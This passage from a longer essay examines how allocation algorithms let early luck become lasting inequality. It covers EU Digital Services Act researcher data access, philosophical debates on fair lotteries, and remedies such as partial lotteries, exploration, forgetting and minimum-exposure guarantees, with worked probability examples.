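The companies that operate allocation systems can run most of these tests themselves because they have the logs and control the software. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, gives outside researchers a legal route to some of the same data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of data they can request, including what individual users saw and did, the data behind recommendations, the results of tests of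 new features, and the prices and quantities of goods sold. Such data would be enough to calculate persistence statistics and measure how long the effect of a random boost lasted.

These access rules apply only to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the services covered include AliExpress, Temu, LinkedIn, Booking.com and TikTok, and the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026. The rules do not cover school authorities or companies that sell screening software to employers.

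The research must also concern a "systemic risk". The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists these risks, including illegal content, harm to elections and negative effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, freedom of expression and consumer protection. Arbitrary, lasting inequality is not on the list. An auditor might argue that a marketplace harms consumers by hiding its better sellers, but no regulator has to agree.

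Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. For internal data, they apply through a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It should answer within 80 working days, and if it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

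The internal route opened at the end of October 2025. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none had obtained data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported from a conference talk that regulators had still not approved any requests. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data on paid political content, which the two researchers filed on the day the route opened and which was rejected almost four months later. The application failed five of the seven criteria. The authorities did not accept the proof that the applicants were university researchers because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise other researchers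 to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

Access to public data has been difficult too. X (formerly Twitter) withdrew its free service for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties to researchers and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). Platforms above the 45-million threshold must also publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits, which a public library makes searchable (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). An auditor can learn from these reports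 which risks a platform has examined, but the tests need data on individual claimants.

Outsiders without access to internal data can still create twin accounts, place random orders and run swap tests on publicly available models. They can also collect public pages repeatedly, or ask users and sellers to donate copies of their own data. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) used public data to track the views, likes, comments and shares of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour, about 557,000 records in all. That is enough to see which videos pulled ahead and when. But a video's views depend both on how often the algorithm showed it and on how people reacted, and only the platform's own logs can separate the two.

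## Lotteries, exploration and other ways to limit lasting luck

An operator who finds that some claimants are locked out because of bad luck can change the system, for example by assigning some orders at random. Whether the change is worth its drawbacks depends partly on the moral question of what people with equal claims deserve when only some can win.

### Do equal claims call for equal chances?

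The philosopher John Broome gave an influential argument that they do. In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good if others owe it to them, for instance because of need or merit, and fairness requires treating equal claims equally. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the perfectly fair choice is to give it to neither. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that a lottery is therefore only second best. It gives both patients the same chance but only one of them the kidney. Unlike giving it to neither, though, a lottery saves a life.

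In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning doubts that anyone has a duty to hold such a lottery. Suppose a rescuer who can save only one of two people has already written a name on a piece of paper. If neither person knows whose name it is, each has the same hope of survival as before a coin toss, and the loser of a coin toss is no better off for having had a chance. Piller replies that in Broome's argument, equal chances matter as one way of treating people equally, not as small benefits.

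Henning's comparison works less well when the allocation repeats, because a rescuer who used the same piece of paper every day would leave people in doubt only once. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that losers are owed both equal chances beforehand and a result that could easily have gone the other way. The first order in a Pólya urn could easily have gone the other way, but once a seller has only 30 of 100 balls, its chance of finishing ahead is about one in 40,000.

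A different complaint is that a lottery leaves results just as unequal as favouritism would. When the English city of Brighton and Hove decided to allocate school places by lottery, there was a public outcry. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defends the lottery but suspects that people were uneasy because they wanted the same education for every child. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that fairness in results always takes priority over the fairness a lottery provides. With a single kidney, the only way to make results equal is to waste it. But if a hundred people compete for ten places in each of ten rounds, rotation gives everyone one place and wastes nothing, so there is no longer a reason to settle for a lottery.

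New claimants keep arriving in most systems, so an operator also has to decide whether earlier draws should count. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses two sailors, A and B, who fall overboard from a ship with one lifebuoy. B wins a coin toss, but before anyone throws the buoy, C and D fall in too. A new draw among B, C and D would give C and D a one-in-three chance each, while A and B would each have had only a one-in-six chance overall because they fell in first. The philosopher Gerard Vong would ignore the first draw and give all four an equal chance, but then B's win makes no difference. Broome's suggestion, which Le Blevennec supports, is to give B a one-in-two chance in the second draw, and C and D one in four each, so that everyone's overall chance is one in four.

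The economist John Harsanyi's theory ranks outcomes by average welfare, so when two people would benefit equally, it gives no reason to hold a lottery instead of just choosing one. On this view, a gap between equally good sellers is harmless. Saunders objects that a school with one place could then always admit a white child over an equally qualified black child. When the choice is repeated, there is a reason to spread orders out even on Harsanyi's view, since a small seller's first order of the month usually matters more than the hundredth. Two sellers with 50 orders each are then better off in total than one with 100 and one with none. Concentrating orders may still be better if practice improves the winner's work.

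### What each change can reach

Some remedies target a single mechanism. Examples include showing pairs of creators in both orders, sending rides to the driver who has earned least, and filtering the discoveries that police patrols feed back into their software. The changes in the table apply more widely.

| Change | Mechanisms it acts on | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among near-ties | Tie-breaking, and rejection by many deciders at once | Reinforcement after a win, and people whose scores are far too low |
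| Exploration | Reinforcement and selective feedback | The effects of past success on skill or reputation |
| Forgetting | Old leads and old mistakes | Reinforcement itself |
| Minimum exposure | Complete exclusion | Gaps between claimants above the minimum |
| Different models | Rejection by many deciders at once | Popularity, and each decider's own selective feedback |

### Lotteries weighted by uncertain scores

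Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to systems that allocate by predicted scores. Their basic lottery picks one person at a time, with chances proportional to each person's claim. Suppose there is one treatment for two patients, whose chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. Always treating the first patient succeeds 51% of the time. A lottery weighted by those figures succeeds 0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02% of the time, about one percentage point less often.

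If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the lottery also lowers the success rate by about one point, because the weaker patient hardly ever wins. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that it would be very unfair if that patient did win. Piller agrees about such cases but thinks Broome's theory has the same implication, since the unfairness of neglecting a much stronger claim outweighs the fairness the lottery adds. The average loss is largest between these extremes. At 80% and 20%, the lottery succeeds 68% of the time instead of 80%. *fair by chance on the use of algorithms in therapeutic decisions* (2026) nevertheless argues that each patient's chance should match her score, even if the therapy may then not go to those who would respond best.

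In response to Hooker, Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. If there are places for a quarter of applicants, the top eighth get one outright, and the next quarter draw lots for the rest. They tested this on Swiss records from 2003 of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help, aiming to pick those who would stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the top quarter by predicted score was right about 63.3% of the time, averaged over three types of model. The partial lottery lowered that by only 0.8%.

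A more targeted version trains 11 models on random halves of the data. People whom all 11 place in the top quarter are selected outright, and the others enter a lottery weighted by how many models placed them there. With one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places and was right 64.1% of the time, against 64.3% without a lottery. Randomising the same number of places around the cut-off gave 63.7%. The targeted version probably loses less accuracy because it uses chance only for people whose placement differs between models.

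A lottery helps people who are repeatedly rejected only if each decider draws separately. Suppose ten employers share a model that rejects 42% of applicants. They switch to accepting the top 45%, rejecting the bottom 30%, and giving each person in the middle 25% a 52% chance of acceptance by lottery. If each employer holds its own draw, almost nobody in the middle fails all ten, and the share rejected everywhere falls from 42% to about 30%. If the vendor draws once and sends the result to all ten employers, that share stays at 42%. In Jain and colleagues' simulations with more than two deciders, a partial lottery that lowered the expected benefit by 2% reduced systemic rejection by more than 20%.

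A lottery band also has edges, so in this example an applicant just inside the band has a 52% chance and one just below it has none. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes rules under which a small change in score can change someone's chance only slightly. For example, the chance could rise by five percentage points for each extra point scored, from 0% at 60 points to 100% at 80. According to *Improving on a Lottery* (2025), randomisation can also reduce the incentive to manipulate a system, since an extra point then slightly improves someone's chance instead of securing a place.

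Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, defends using lotteries instead of fixed cut-offs against the further objections that lotteries should only break exact ties and that they are no better than other arbitrary ways of choosing. Jain and colleagues answer a version of the second objection by pointing out that inconsistent human judgement is no substitute for a lottery, because its errors fall more heavily on marginalised groups. They do not extend the argument to criminal trials, where each case must be judged on its own and defendants are not competing for a scarce good.

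If wins raise later scores, a weighted lottery may not close the gap that luck opens. Suppose two applicants each start with a score of one, and every win adds one to the winner's score. A lottery with chances proportional to scores is then a Pólya urn, in which the gap does not close on average. This is still better than giving every place to the first winner.

### Exploration

Exploration weakens reinforcement by giving some chances without regard to past success. Suppose a marketplace gives a share e of its orders to two identical sellers by coin toss, and the rest in proportion to past orders. If one seller has a share x of the N orders so far, its chance of the next is

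e/2 + (1 − e)x = x − e(x − 1/2).

This is less than x for the leader. One more order changes the share by the difference between the result and x, divided by N + 1, so the expected gap x − 1/2 shrinks by a fraction e/(N + 1). As the total grows from N₀ to N, the reductions multiply:

(1 − e/(N₀ + 1)) × (1 − e/(N₀ + 2)) × ... × (1 − e/N) ≈ (N₀/N)^e.

The approximation holds because the logarithm of the product is about −e times the sum of 1/n from N₀ + 1 to N, and that sum is about ln(N/N₀). The gap therefore halves when total orders grow by a factor of 2^(1/e). The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of a seller's share after 1,000 orders, when both sellers start with one ball.

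| Share of orders given out evenly | Growth in total orders that halves an early gap | Typical distance from a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the gap never halves on average | 29 points |
| 5% | about a millionfold | 23 points |
| 10% | about a thousandfold | 18 points |
| 20% | 32-fold | 12 points |
| 50% | fourfold | 4 points |
| 100% | twofold | 2 points |

*Friedman vs. Pólya* (2025) proves a related result for an urn that sometimes also adds balls of the colour not drawn. The shares end up where they would if it always did, however rarely it does so and whatever the starting balls. So even a little exploration eventually closes a gap, but at a rate of 5% or 10%, few sellers would still be in business by then. Exploration prevents gaps much better than it closes them, because a coin toss can still move the shares during the first few orders.

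If reinforcement is steeper than proportional, a small amount of exploration is not enough to close a gap, even in the long run. With reinforcement exponent g and exploration share e, a small gap shrinks only if (1 − e)g is below 1. That requires more than 9% exploration at g = 1.1 and more than 50% at g = 2. At g = 2 with 10% exploration, one seller settles at about 95% of the orders.

Exploration doesn't make buyers worse off if the sellers are equally good. If the usual choice would satisfy 90% of buyers and a random seller would satisfy 70%, then sending 10% of buyers to random sellers lowers overall satisfaction by two percentage points.

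Many systems already explore to learn, but that does not necessarily treat equals equally. Thompson sampling, a common method, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws a random value from each range, and picks the option with the highest value. Suppose two workers succeed at every job, and the platform starts from a uniform prior. After they have done n₁ and n₂ jobs, the first worker gets the next job with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2), the same rule as in the Pólya urn. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) reports 10,000 simulated runs of 10,000 choices between two identical options, in which every split of the choices was about equally likely.

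Both options perform equally well, so a lopsided split doesn't hurt the platform's results, and the platform has no reason to notice it. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) shows that UCB, another standard method, divides choices evenly between equally good options. UCB scores each option by its estimated success plus a bonus, which is larger for options the system has tried less. An operator who wants to keep Thompson sampling can make it behave more predictably when options are equally good by widening the ranges it draws from.

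A system can explore by guaranteeing everyone some trials, which counters selective feedback. The platform in the earlier example dropped about 41% of workers who would have succeeded 70% of the time. If it gave everyone ten jobs before judging them, only about 5% of these workers would be below the cut-off at that point. But workers who succeed 30% of the time would also get ten jobs, instead of two or three.

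Public services face a similar trade-off, because randomising who gets help shows whether a programme works but gives some of that help to people who need it less. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) used data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to design rules that favour people in greater need but still assign help partly at random. These rules often kept 90% of the benefit of the best possible targeting, and needed fewer than twice as many people as a fully randomised trial to estimate the programme's average effect. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) applies the idea to waiting lists by randomising which priority queue applicants join.

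### Forgetting

A system can also give old events less weight. A decaying counter might multiply a seller's count by 0.999 whenever the market receives an order, a rolling window might count only the last 90 days, and a reset sets every count to zero.

Forgetting alone can make things worse, since an urn that holds only a hundred balls eventually loses one of its two colours. It works much better with exploration. The 0.999 counter holds the equivalent of about 1,000 orders, so at an exploration rate of e, each new order shrinks the expected gap by a fraction e/1,000, however old the market is. At 10% exploration, the gap halves after about 6,900 orders. A market that keeps its full history and has already had 1,000 orders would need about a million more.

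Shares also keep fluctuating when the memory is short, because each new order has more weight. With 10% exploration, a seller's share typically stays within about 3.5 percentage points of 50% if the memory covers 1,000 orders, and within about 11 points if it covers 100.

If a marketplace with proportional reinforcement resets every season, each season's split is a new random draw, so luck partly averages out. After nine seasons, a seller's average share is typically about 10 percentage points from one half, compared with 29 without resets. But the operator has to clear everything that would give the old leaders a head start, including followers, reviews and any model trained on last season's clicks.

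The main drawback of discarding old records is that they contain useful information. If a seller satisfies 90% of buyers, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points when based on 10,000 orders and 3 points when based on only the last 100. A marketplace can avoid much of this loss of precision by discarding the number of orders a seller has had but keeping the seller's return and complaint rates.

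Old failures are different, because someone who gets no work cannot improve their success rate. In the example with the 70% workers, the platform could erase the records of those it dropped and try them again. After two erasures, about 7% of the 70% workers (0.41³) would still be shut out, instead of 41%. The platform would also give the bad workers another two or three jobs after each erasure.

### Minimum exposure

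A guaranteed minimum prevents complete exclusion. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, illustrate exclusion with a platform that shows one creator to each of 210 users. Of these users, 200 prefer Creator 1 and ten prefer Creator 2. If all users see their favourite, Creator 2 gets about 5% of the showings. In the model, creators with less than about 10% tend to quit. If Creator 2 quits, the value that the ten users get from their best available creator falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

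Guaranteeing every creator just over 10% of showings would probably keep Creator 2, but it would lower users' immediate satisfaction by about 13%, mostly because 21 people would have to see Creator 3. If the guarantee were instead proportional to how much users would like each creator, keeping Creator 2 would lower immediate satisfaction by only about 3%.

De Pasquale and colleagues' example assumes that the platform knows what users would like. A real platform estimates this from past behaviour, so a guarantee based on users' preferences might give very little to a good creator with an unlucky start. An equal minimum avoids this problem, but it has to be small when there are many claimants. It can also leave lasting inequality, since two equal sellers who are each guaranteed 20% of exposure could still be split 70–30 indefinitely. To limit lasting luck, the guarantee also has to apply to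 individuals, because exposure guaranteed to a whole group of creators could go entirely to its luckiest members.

Minimums are easier to meet over a period than at every moment. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum proposed in 2018 that the attention people receive should match their relevance over a series of rankings, since no single ranking can give equal attention to two equally good results. If the top position gets 100 views and the second gets 40, two equally relevant sellers who swap places in each new ranking average 70 views each.

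De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple way to keep such a promise. Suppose a platform has promised a creator 100 showings over ten days. By the start of day five, the creator should have had 40 but has had only 20. The platform multiplies the shortfall of 20 by a fixed factor, say 0.01, and adds the result, 0.2, to the creator's ranking score. The bonus disappears once the creator catches up. A news site can therefore give sports writers most of their promised exposure at weekends, when many sports readers visit, with little loss of relevance. Over longer periods, De Pasquale and colleagues argue, guarantees can even improve a platform's overall performance, because they keep useful creators from leaving. Their evidence is a small model with chosen numbers, so how often this holds on real platforms is unknown.

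### Different models for different deciders

Using different models addresses Creel and Hellman's concern that one arbitrary judgement can shut a person out everywhere, but retraining the same model may not be enough. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) compared ways of producing equally good models and found that changing the features or the training data led to more distinct sets of winners than reordering the data or slightly altering the weights. Even then, the models produced far fewer distinct allocations than were possible at the same quality. The paper suggests that randomising the decisions may work better than looking for more models.

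Separate models can also be worse than a shared one that pools everyone's information, as Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulation showed. Employers could keep the pooled model and each run their own lottery among applicants near the cut-off. This would help borderline applicants, but those the model rates far too low would still need a trial to show that the rating is wrong.

### When concentration is worth keeping

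Spreading chances evenly can do harm when people benefit from making the same choice. Arthur's drivers need to agree on a side of the road, and with 10% exploration, one driver in twenty would take the wrong side. Concentrating work can also give people useful practice, and one translator who has done a hundred jobs may serve clients better than two who have done fifty each. The T-shirt market has neither benefit, so spreading its orders more widely would probably do buyers little harm.

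Where concentration is useful, an operator can still limit the role of luck in deciding who benefits. It can choose the leader by lottery at the start and, if the skill or standard can be passed on, set a fixed term so that others get a turn later. It could also hold an auction in which the winning bid compensates the loser, which Saunders describes as one claimant buying out the other's half. Saunders warns that auctions are unfair when bidders' wealth is already unjustly unequal, and an auction held after one seller has collected most of the orders would have that problem.
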